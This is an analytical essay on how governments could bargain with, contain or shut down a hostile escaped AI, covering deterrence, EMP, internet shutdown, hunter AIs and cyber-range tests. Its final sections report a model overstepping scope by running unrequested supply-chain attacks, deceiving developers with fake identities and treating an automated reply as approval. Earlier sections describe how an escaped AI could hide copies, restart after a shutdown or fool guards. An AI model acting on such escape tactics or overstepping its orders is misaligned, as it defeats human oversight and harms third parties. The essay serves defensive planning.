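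An obvious offer is a legal right not to be deleted. In Salib and Goldstein's example, humans keep the AI working for them but treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 from fighting, and humans would get only 3,000 from leaving the AI alone, so both prefer this arrangement. But it is fragile. If a successful attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans have to give up at least 1,000 to keep the AI obedient, which leaves them with 2,999 at most. They would then do better to leave the AI alone, but the AI's best response to that is to attack. The right also burdens humans for as long as it lasts, so the AI has reason to expect that they will repeal it.

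Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should have the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, as companies do. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. But small trades could still be worthwhile. For example, humans own the computers that AIs need, and could offer computing time in exchange for a new vaccine. In an example where each trade is worth 3 to each side, each has gained 5,001 after 1,667 trades, more than it could have gained by attacking. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so fines and other penalties could begin to deter it.

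Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting (valuing later gains less than immediate ones) and say that including it would generally just mean more trades. That is true only if the discount is tiny. Suppose that after each trade there is a probability *h* that trading ends for good. Each side can then expect a total of 3/*h* from trade, however long the game could go on. This exceeds the 5,000 needed to make peace the better choice only if *h* is below 0.06 per cent. With one trade a day, a 20 per cent chance each year that trade will break down is about enough to make attacking the better choice. Larger trades would make peace more stable, but an AI whose developer regularly retires old models would have good reason to doubt that trade with it would continue.

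There is some evidence that trade makes people less violent. In one randomised trial that the article cites, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This finding may not apply to an advanced AI, which, unlike those voters, might be able to copy itself and expect to become many times more powerful within a few years.

### Why neither side could trust the other

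The model of trade also keeps the prize for attacking fixed at 5,000, even though the AI's power may be growing. Goldstein thinks this growth would be one of the main obstacles to peace. An AI might accept a quarter of the resources in good faith today, then demand half next year once it was stronger. Humans who expected this would be tempted to attack while they still could, and an AI that expected them to attack would be tempted to go first. Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that preventive wars, which aim to stop a rival from growing stronger, share a mechanism with pre-emptive attacks. Better information wouldn't solve this problem, because both sides could agree exactly on who was stronger and still be unable to trust that a deal would last.

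Salib and Goldstein reply that contracts create new wealth, so one side's gain need not be the other's loss, as it is with concessions. Contracts help only if the gains from trade grow at least as fast as the gains from winning a war. In his own paper, Goldstein also recommends limits on how quickly AI improves, which would address the cause directly, but only before an AI escapes.

Some of the things humans would most want from a deal are especially hard to trade. Goldstein's example is an off-switch, which would weaken the AI as soon as the deal took effect and leave it relying on people not to press it. He compares this to bargaining over the Golan Heights, the high ground between Israel and Syria, which gives whoever holds it an advantage in the next dispute. In a crisis, the location of an AI's copies would be similarly hard to trade. If the AI revealed them all, the defender could destroy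 them and break the deal, and the defender would have no way to tell whether the AI had kept a few back.

Humans would also struggle to make their side of the deal believable. A president could promise to keep one copy of the AI running on a protected server, but a successor could order it switched off, and the promise wouldn't bind other countries. The AI couldn't sue over a broken promise unless the law changed along the lines Salib and Goldstein propose.

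AI might eventually make promises easier to believe. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that an AI system could, for instance, commit itself to erasing private information it has been shown, but also warns that the same ability could enable extortion and brinkmanship. A system that could prove it would keep a promise could also prove it would carry out a threat, even after doing so had become pointless.

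### What happens when the AI no longer needs people

Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to AIs of moderate power, meaning roughly human-level systems with a wide margin either way. They accept that a much stronger AI might need nothing from humans and have nothing to fear from them. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) raises the more general objection that trade protects humans only while the AI depends on what they supply or they can do it serious damage.

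Mohseni's model calculates how much leverage humans need. Suppose AI has made resources four times as productive in human hands, so people need only a quarter of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI. An AI that cares nothing for them will agree to leave them better off than they were before AI only if doing without their work and infrastructure would cut its output by more than a quarter, assuming a quarter of the resources is also enough to keep that work and infrastructure going. If the AI doesn't need people at all, they must be able to destroy more than a quarter of what it could produce. As the AI becomes more productive, the same amount of damage is a smaller share of its output, so a threat that works today may not work later.

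Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that human leverage will disappear. New kinds of work might keep AI dependent on people. Salib and Goldstein also argue that humans could stay useful even if AI were better at everything, because an AI's time might be too valuable to spend on lesser tasks. Under this principle, which economists call comparative advantage, trading can be better than not trading, but an AI strong enough to seize the land and power stations would compare trade with conquest. Mohseni cites the economics writer Noah Smith, who is otherwise optimistic but grants that if energy can be turned into computing, starving humans to make more AI could be profitable.

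A country under attack does not need a deal that leaves it better off than it was before AI. It might gladly accept one that left it poorer, and the model allows for such deals. But the country would be relying on shrinking leverage, so the deal would be most useful for gaining time to strengthen its defences.

### When a government is behind the attack

A rival government that is using an AI as a weapon has cities, an economy and leaders to protect, and diplomats can reach it. It can also expect the defender to stop threatening it if it calls off the attack, because the defender objects to the attack, not to the government's existence. Copies of the AI matter much less in this case, since a government that controls its AI can order all of them to stop.

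Generous and colleagues think deterrence could survive in some cases of this kind, but they see several ways it could fail. Deterrence requires an attacker to expect that the victim will identify it. Satellites can detect a missile launch and scientists can trace nuclear material, but a sophisticated cyberattack or a slow-acting biological weapon might be impossible to trace. AI might also help a rival prevent the United States from retaliating, and the forces that would retaliate change slowly. For example, construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the Navy plans to use the class until late this century. It is also unclear which attacks on AI infrastructure a government would treat as an act of war.

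Governments can also misjudge each other's strength and distrust each other's promises. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that these problems, especially distrust, create a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. The same problems would affect threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects.

Threatening a government does little good once its AI has escaped, because the government can't call the AI off. A threat made beforehand might encourage the government to be careful, but it would also give the government a reason to hide an escape when the defender most needed to know. Threats could also fail if the AI is a weapon that the government controls poorly. The government might give in and order the AI to stop, but if the AI kept going, the defender would see only that the attack had continued.

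## Engineering studies of how to stop an AI that has spread

If threats and offers both fail, the defender has to take away the computers, networks and electricity the AI runs on. The main engineering study of the most drastic ways to do this is the November 2025 paper by Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND. According to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), he was reacting to people who "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work or would cause as many problems as they solved.

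Vermeer assumed that the AI had spread around the world or soon would, and that officials already considered it an imminent and catastrophic threat. He looked for measures the United States could conceivably take alone, quickly and with worldwide effect, and chose a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI. He left out deterrence, persuasion, and local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. He briefly considered air strikes and high-powered microwave weapons but dropped them because they would be hard to use globally. His pessimistic conclusions therefore concern the worst case, and readers can infer little from them about an AI that still runs in only a few places.

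### Electromagnetic pulse

Engineers divide the pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion into three parts. E1 is very fast and intense, and induces high voltages in anything that conducts electricity. E2 resembles lightning. E3 is slower and can wreck the equipment that carries power across a country. Vermeer's option relies on E1 to destroy the AI's computers. He treats the damage from E3 mainly as a side effect, though a power cut would also hinder the AI.

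E1 peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre. That puts about 500 volts into an antenna one centimetre long, which can be enough to destroy small components. Increasing the bomb's size beyond a certain point barely strengthens the field.

Buildings greatly weaken an electromagnetic pulse. Metal walls without windows reduce the field tenfold, so an antenna that would pick up about 500 volts outdoors would pick up about 50 inside. Concrete and masonry help less, but still significantly. Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well protected, and Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that some data centres are shielded against such pulses. Long wires collect more energy than short ones, so equipment on long cables is the most vulnerable. A pulse might therefore spare much of the hostile AI's hardware and still black out the cities around it, but nobody can find out without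 setting one off.

A single explosion also produces a strong pulse over only a limited area. To produce the strongest fields, it has to happen at an altitude below about 100 kilometres. The pulse can then reach more than a million square kilometres, but over most of that area it has less than half its peak strength. It exceeds 75 per cent of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. Vermeer therefore estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover an area as large as the contiguous United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. At the same rate, covering all of the world's land would take about 1,500. The atmosphere would need an unknown amount of time to recover between explosions, and copies of the AI outside the first areas would have some warning.

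Aiming only at known data centres would take far fewer weapons, but a defender that knows where they are could cut their power instead, as Vermeer points out, and do much less harm. The pulse is worth considering only when nobody knows where the AI is running, and that case takes the most weapons.

Other nuclear powers might retaliate, because the United States would be using nuclear weapons to cripple their infrastructure. Unless it communicated with them beforehand and had some way to prove its intentions, they could not tell the attack from a pre-emptive strike. Even if nobody retaliated, people would lose the computing, communications and power they needed to keep fighting, while the AI might recover from backups or keep using shielded robots.

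Vermeer concludes that the pulse "may not be a viable technical option". This understates the problem, because his case for it depends on the hardware failing, enough suitable weapons being available, the pulse harming the AI more than it harms humanity, and every nuclear-armed state holding its fire.

### Shutting down the internet

Cutting the AI's communications would make it harder for the AI to copy itself to new machines and coordinate its existing copies. A government could try to do this by disrupting internet routing or the domain name system, or by disconnecting cables.

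The internet consists of roughly 200,000 networks, each controlled by one organisation. They direct traffic using the border gateway protocol, in which each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach. If the biggest operators, known as Tier 1 providers, withdrew all their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. To force this, the US government would have to take control of almost all these companies at the same time, but most are probably outside the country and nobody publishes a full list. Monitoring systems would detect the withdrawal and might reverse it automatically.

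Some networks check these announcements against digital certificates. The certificates depend on five regional registries, so a government might be able to revoke them instead and make the biggest networks unreachable. But this would affect only networks that use the checks. In an unrepresentative 2022 survey of organisations that had signed up to secure routing, only 15 per cent had reviewed or tested the checks.

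The domain name system might be easier to shut down, but losing it would hurt people far more than software. The system converts names that people can remember into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its top level consists of 13 root servers, which 12 organisations operate, with nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of the 12 organisations have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so the US government might be able to get all the root servers shut down quickly. However, many other servers store earlier answers, so it would take about a day for most lookups to fail. An AI could also store the addresses it needed and do without names.

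Disconnecting cables would be harder to bypass. Networks pass traffic to one another at internet exchange points, and submarine cables reportedly carry more than 99 per cent of traffic between continents. Vermeer cites counts of more than 1,500 active exchange points and more than 600 active and planned submarine cables. But traffic is heavily concentrated. By one estimate, 50 to 70 per cent of internet traffic in 2016 passed through the data centres of Loudoun County, Virginia. Vermeer thinks disabling the top 10 to 20 exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of traffic.

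Remaining traffic would reroute through satellites, domestic links and the private cables of big technology companies. A full disconnection would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and Vermeer considers it physically impossible in the time available.

Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, replies that a shutdown doesn't have to be complete to disrupt an AI, though he expects the AI would still spread. How much a partial shutdown helps depends on what the AI is sending. Sending a terabyte of model weights takes a little over two hours at a gigabit per second, and more than nine days at a hundredth of that speed. An instruction from one copy to another may be only a few kilobytes, and would arrive almost at once at either speed. Slowing the internet therefore hinders the spread of a large model much more than it hinders coordination between existing copies, so it would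 be most useful early on.

Such a shutdown would also be extremely expensive, because industrial control systems, finance, traffic control and military functions all rely on the internet. Defenders would have to coordinate their search for the AI without the internet, and none of Vermeer's shutdown methods would remove any copies of it.

The AI could also prepare for the end of the shutdown. Gruetzemacher describes a small program, hidden on home devices, that reads the news for signs that the authorities are relaxing their measures and then restarts the AI. Defenders could avoid this by leaving the networks off indefinitely or by replacing them and the computers attached to them. He doubts that anyone would do either unless the AI had already done nearly existential damage.

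### Sending specialised AI after it

Vermeer thinks specialised AI is more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown, though he calls it highly speculative. One design is "digital vermin", which he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist. These programs would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the hostile AI needs. They resemble malware that secretly mines cryptocurrency on other people's computers, except that their calculations would be useless. They would not have to understand or even recognise the AI, but they would have to break into machines the AI already controlled and keep rewriting themselves as it tried to remove them.

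The other design, a "hunter/killer AI", would search each machine for the hostile AI and delete it. It would need to be good at breaking into systems, able to beat an adaptable opponent with a lot of computing power, and either under human control or reliably aligned. Vermeer suspects that no system could be both strong enough and controllable, because limits on the hunter's actions may cause it to lose to an unrestricted opponent. A separate AI could supervise the hunter, but might restrict it too much for it to win.

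Digital vermin would pose a cruder version of the same control problem. Vermeer would ideally build in a kill switch, but he gives two reasons to leave it out: recovery might have to come second to stopping the AI, and the hostile AI might find the switch and use it. Without a switch, programs built to survive removal would still be on the world's computers after the crisis. Earlier self-spreading programs, from the Morris worm of 1988 to NotPetya in 2017, went further than their makers expected. Vermeer describes his AI tools as narrow models with little or no agency, but programs that evolve to outwit an intelligent opponent hardly fit that description.

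He assumes it would be easy to give a hunter AI hacking skill, since the hostile AI would presumably have it already. That is reasonable, but a hunter built with the same methods as the hostile AI might have the same fault. This is a strong argument that the best defence would be an AI nobody can rely on.

The hunter's one real advantage would be computing power, because a government could give it whole data centres while the hostile AI would have to steal from scattered machines. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the limits that keep the hunter under control, if capability depends on computing power in practice.

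Some of the work may not need an autonomous hunter. If the hostile AI is a developer's own escaped model, the developer knows what the weights file looks like, and network owners could scan their machines for pieces of it with ordinary software. The scanner would pose no danger. An AI that expected the search could encrypt or alter the file, so a clean scan would be only weak evidence that a machine held no copy, but each copy found would still help.

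Vermeer suggests sending in the AI tools first and restricting the internet afterwards. Gruetzemacher prefers the reverse, because hunting down copies doesn't quickly cut off the computers, networks and power that the AI depends on. His order is probably better against an AI that is spreading fast, but the tools need a network to travel on. Defenders could reconnect one isolated region at a time and search it before moving to the next, though this would prolong the shutdown.

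### Closing the places where it runs

Since worldwide action by one country looks unreliable, Vermeer recommends planning with other governments before a crisis, so that they can respond together with many local and national measures. He didn't study those measures, but they are probably more useful than the ones he did study.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an off switch works only if people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and stop it without creating a greater hazard. Identifying it may be difficult because, as Somani and colleagues note, experts have not agreed on the best warning signs.

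The most precise measure is to suspend the AI's cloud accounts, which does not affect other customers. But the cloud company has to know which accounts to suspend, and an AI with stolen passwords may be using a real customer's account and have access to others.

Shutting down a whole data centre or cloud region cuts off every account there at once, including those of hospitals and banks. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) see no technological obstacle to restricting AI at the data-centre level, for example with kill switches for the chips. But they say that controls built into the chips themselves, and controls on consumer computers, don't yet exist even as working prototypes.

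Cutting the power works even if the AI has locked staff out of the controls. But most large data centres have batteries and diesel generators, so the machines may keep running until someone goes in to shut them down or the fuel runs out. The utility may also be unable to cut off one site without cutting off its neighbours.

A missile is faster, but it kills people and destroys the logs that might show where other copies went. It may also start a war if it hits foreign soil. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. That limit matters more if an escaped AI could be at any of 300 sites than if it is running at three known ones.

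Gruetzemacher proposes taking a measure once the damage from the incident exceeds roughly what the measure itself would cause. This would work for a slow incident, but if an AI is copying itself, officials may wait until the less damaging measures no longer work. A better rule would compare the damage from the measure with the damage the AI is likely to do if left alone, although officials will find that future damage much harder to estimate.

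For accidents, such as AI systems that trigger one another faster than people can follow, Gruetzemacher would use automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading or shut down a nuclear reactor. A breaker should disconnect the system by default if someone tampers with it. Against a system that resists, he wants officials to escalate deliberately and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. But officials may have to choose a response before they know which kind of incident they face.

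### How much hardware it needs and how well it can hide

A hostile AI that uses more computing power can do more, but fewer places can host it and it is easier to find. The value of every local measure depends on this trade-off. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run.

A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, for example, has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, or 141 per chip. That is just enough for the largest open models, whose weights Barnett estimates at about a terabyte. Such a server draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

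| Copies running | Chips | Power, without cooling | A single place that could host them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 kilowatts | An office or workshop |
| 100 | 800 | 1 megawatt | A small commercial data centre |
| 10,000 | 80,000 | 100 megawatts | A very large data centre |

A single copy could hide almost anywhere with a good electricity supply, but a building that draws 100 megawatts would be hard to overlook. Agents working on separate tasks need little contact with one another, so 10,000 copies could in principle run in 10,000 offices, but very few offices own such servers. Barnett reports that the vast majority of AI chips, measured by performance, are in relatively few large data centres. The number of unwatched servers therefore limits a hidden AI more than the size of any one site does. Each server can also handle several tasks at once, so a few of them could support more agents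 than the table suggests.

A hostile AI might also hide inside a large data centre, among thousands of ordinary customers. The authorities would know where the building was but not which of its machines to turn off. Having many chips in one place helps the defender only if the data centre's operator can tell what is running on them.

The trade-off favours the defender more if the AI wants to train a stronger successor. A system in hiding couldn't easily gather 10,000 chips, so for now it could keep working but would struggle to improve itself by large-scale training. Barnett describes two trends that may weaken this protection. Researchers are learning to spread training over many small sites, and the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability is falling, by estimates that range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the threefold rate, a training run that takes 10,000 chips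 today would take about 370 of the same chips in three years. At the sixtyfold rate, it would take about 170 chips in one year and about 3 in two years. These estimates vary too widely to predict how long the protection will last.

Barnett recommends building location checks into new chips and encouraging small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it, which would keep most chips in buildings governments know about. Smuggling and the growing number of chips in smaller countries make this harder. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge in their earlier paper that such measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI development.

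Even a complete register of chips wouldn't show whether copies of the weights remained on ordinary storage. Training leaves many copies on many machines, and Barnett says verifying that a developer has deleted them all is an unsolved problem. He concludes that it would be much easier never to train a catastrophically dangerous model. But he is asking how governments could restrain AI for years with high confidence, which is harder than surviving an attack. A defender can tolerate an inactive copy on a forgotten drive as long as no one can run it at scale.

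### Hardening infrastructure in advance

Governments could also reduce the harm a hostile AI could do even if nobody managed to stop it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, argue that a superintelligence would still be bound by the limits of computation, information theory and physics. Building on this, Gruetzemacher thinks defenders need only make important equipment depend on limits such a system can't get round, rather than outsmart it. For example, robots could have hardware that stops them working unless people regularly send a cryptographic authorisation. Power stations could keep a physical shutdown control that no software can override, and require two people on site to restart them.

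Measures like these would leave the AI with methods that might fail, such as persuading people. The RAND proposal would make persuasion harder by requiring several people to act together. Suppose an AI has a 30 per cent chance of fooling any one guard. If five guards must all agree and each decides independently, its chance of fooling them all is about 0.24 per cent. An AI that tried this once at each of 1,000 sites would still have a 91 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. With ten guards at every site, that figure drops to about 0.6 per cent. Adding guards helps this much only if their mistakes are independent, and a convincing forged order from the head of government might fool all ten at once.

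*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that attackers with human abilities have already defeated many of the safeguards RAND has in mind. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, crossed an air gap to reach computers that weren't connected to the internet. Attackers can also manipulate people into opening a shielded room or giving away a password. These examples are a good reason not to rely on any single safeguard, but they don't refute the idea of hardening. The air gap forced Stuxnet's makers to find a slower, harder way in, and that delay is much of what a defender hopes to gain.

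The post's other objections are harder to answer. RAND's approach calls for repeated, thorough security reviews, which could take years, and there wouldn't be enough time if AI improved quickly. There is also an enormous amount to protect, including weapons, food, water, nuclear plants and self-driving cars, and an AI that invented a new kind of weapon might bypass all the defenses. The author still thinks the attempt is worthwhile.

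Hardening can also help a country withstand its own emergency measures. At present an internet shutdown might do so much harm that no president would order it in time. If water companies and hospitals could manage for a week without a connection, the order would be much easier to give, and Gruetzemacher argues that an AI considering an attack would then have to take the threat of a shutdown seriously. He suggests starting with food supplies. Researchers have studied how to feed populations after a global catastrophe, but he says no state has acted on their findings.

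Governments may not want to pay for protection against something that many officials consider science fiction. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, offers a more ordinary reason to pay for it. He expects frequent AI accidents, well short of catastrophe, whose costs will reduce what countries gain from AI. A country that copes well with these accidents could therefore overtake one that adopted the technology first. He cites a survey of firms already using AI in which only one in five said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want the United States to prioritize resilience and avoiding disaster, however AI develops.

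Preparing for accidents won't fully prepare a country for an attack, because an attacker can find the backup generators and disable them first. But much of the equipment and training is the same. A hospital that can work from paper records for a week is better prepared for a faulty software update and for a government's decision to switch off the network.

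## Tests of AI systems in cyber attack and defence

A country needs these preparations more urgently if a hostile AI could get through its existing defences. Testing this on a working power grid would be unsafe, so researchers use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. Ranges provide fairly good evidence about how well AI can attack, but there is less evidence about how well it can defend. Anyone using AI for defence also needs to know whether it will stay within its orders.

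### Attacking a network that nobody is guarding

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first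 model to complete Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control equipment, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) and expects models to do better with a larger allowance, which a state could easily afford.

Neither range had active defenders, and the models were not penalised for actions that would set off alarms on a real network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to. Without active defenders, an attacker with a 30 per cent success rate can keep trying, and will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 97 per cent of the time. If defenders have an even chance of noticing the attacker and shutting it out for good after each failed attempt, its overall chance of success falls to about 46 per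 cent, even if it can otherwise keep trying indefinitely.

AISI also tests models on shorter tasks that need a single skill, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of task leading models could complete 80 per cent of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, which take experts at least eight hours, on every attempt. AISI could no longer use these tasks to measure the limits of the best models, and it could not say whether the faster progress would last.

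### A better-protected network

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive research and has separate login systems for its offices, network managers and laboratory. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and automated software looks for attacks on individual machines. Nobody planted a way in for the models, which started without passwords and had to gain administrative control of the laboratory's systems.

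AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy cybersecurity test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved it in every run they completed.

| Range | Model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
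| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models formed theories about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. A defence that assumes the attacker will use familiar methods is therefore weaker than it was a year ago.

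The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse. No person or AI responded to the attack, one of Windows' security features was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. AISI had also misconfigured a router, which gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's admission that the models began from "a position of assumed compromise". That is a serious flaw in a test of whether AI can break in from outside, but it matters less to a military planner, who has to assume that a rival state may already have a spy inside or a stolen password.

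Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Both points are fair, but the second is more worrying for an organisation such as a water company with old software and no night shift.

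OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", the top level on its own scale of cyber risk, partly because the model had found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them into a working attack. The security company Irregular got less alarming results when it tested Astra against current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol but had no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and that its score for evading detection barely changed. Both findings can be true, because the targets were different and "hardened" is a loose term. The evasion score is the most encouraging result for defenders, because it suggests that models' ability to break in has improved much more than their ability to stay hidden.

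The tests so far show that a hostile AI could beat the defences of many organisations that have no one actively guarding them. It is not yet known whether it could beat an alert security team. AISI has said it will build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, which should provide much better evidence on this question.

### Finding a flaw, fixing it and installing the fix

The best-known public test of AI in cyber defence is the AI Cyber Challenge, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran for two years. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that searched widely used open-source software for flaws and wrote patches without human help. By DARPA's count, the systems found 54 of the organisers' planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task.

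That is close to the $168 that GPT-6.2 Astra needed to break into Zero Energy. The tasks are too different for the comparison to show which side has the advantage, but a lack of money is clearly not holding either side back.

Time is a bigger problem for defenders, because they have to fix flaws as well as find them. AI can search code day and night on as many machines as its owner will pay for, and it finds flaws faster as models improve. Patching is slower. An AI can write a patch in minutes, but the people who maintain the software still have to test that it removes the flaw without breaking anything else, and a volunteer who looks after a small project may suddenly have fifty patches to review.

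Installing the patch is usually the slowest step, and the one AI helps with least. The maker of a program can publish one patch for everybody, but thousands of owners then have to apply it. A bank may do so overnight, while a power station may wait for its next planned shutdown and a warship until it is back in port. Some equipment is so old that nobody makes patches for it any more. Meanwhile, attackers can study a published patch to learn what it fixes, then attack those who haven't installed it. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours, not days, and to take offline any systems they can't patch or monitor.

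Better AI could therefore make defenders less safe for a while. If it finds flaws ten times faster but owners install patches no faster, attackers will know about more unfixed flaws. The long-run outlook is better because developers can search their code before release and fix flaws before customers have to patch them. Developers can also see all of their own source code, which attackers often can't.

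An organisation that runs its own software can fix it much faster. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several leading models to look for mistakes in the set-up of a test copy of their research platform. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. They didn't have to persuade anyone else to install the fixes, which would be the hardest part for a ministry with hundreds of suppliers.

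### AI attackers against AI defenders

Few experiments have tested AI at fighting off an attack in progress, which is different from repairing software in advance. In one series of 20 experiments, AI agents imitated five well-known hacking groups and attacked two simulated networks, a company's and a military's. Other AI agents defended both networks using ordinary monitoring software. The outcome depended entirely on the network. The attackers took over between 2 and 12 machines on the company's network in all ten experiments, regardless of which of two models was defending it. A network's design may therefore matter more than which AI defends it, although two networks are too few to be sure.

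Simbian, a security vendor, tested whether 11 models could spot attacks in records from real systems. All of them fell well short of what a stand-alone defender would need, according to SecurityBrief. Simbian has some interest in showing that models need additional products around them, but British government teams came to a similar view when they tried leading models in their own cyber defence. The teams got the best results by giving models narrow tasks within a fixed process and having an expert check anything important.

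Models can attack for 15 hours without help but still need supervision when they defend. One likely reason is that mistakes do less harm to an attacker than to a defender. An attacking AI can fail ninety times and still succeed on the next attempt, while a defensive AI has to judge an enormous amount of harmless activity correctly. If a network records a million harmless events a day and the model misjudges one in a thousand, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, far too many to let it disconnect machines on its own.

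### Whether a defensive AI would stay within its orders

A defensive AI could be strong enough but still too unreliable to use. The most relevant measurements come from a simulation in which AISI gave models a security task, limited which systems they could touch, and counted how often they carried out a supply-chain attack on targets outside those limits. A supply-chain attack corrupts software that other people use. AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block this kind of activity.

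In AISI's simulations, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, although nobody had asked for one. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI published the results on 28 September 2026 as *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra also used fake identities in some runs to deceive developers and argue against accurate security reviews. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets. Help Net Security gives no rate for these later attacks, so it is unclear how much the clearer wording helped.

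Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A request for permission is a useful safeguard only if a person answers it, and officers may not have time to answer during a fast attack.

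Even if a single agent is unlikely to go out of bounds, the chance that at least one agent in a team will do so can be high. If each of ten agents independently had a 29.2 per cent chance of going out of bounds, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 97 per cent. With a 6.3 per cent chance each, it would be about 48 per cent.

These rates may not apply outside the simulation. AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs that the environment was simulated. In AISI's test on the live internet, also with the classifiers off, agents took unapproved actions in about 8 per cent of runs. OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such behaviour, but a military would probably need to remove at least some of them, because a defensive AI that hunts a hostile one across other people's machines has to do much of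 what they block.

OpenAI ranks the models the other way round in its own tests, and says Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time in one OpenAI test, while Astra never did. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result, but both sets of figures could be accurate, because a model may respect the limits of one task and ignore those of another. A ministry therefore can't rely on a single reliability score. It would have to test a model on the job it wanted done, with the permissions and filters the model would have in use, and even that would miss kinds of failure nobody had thought to test for.

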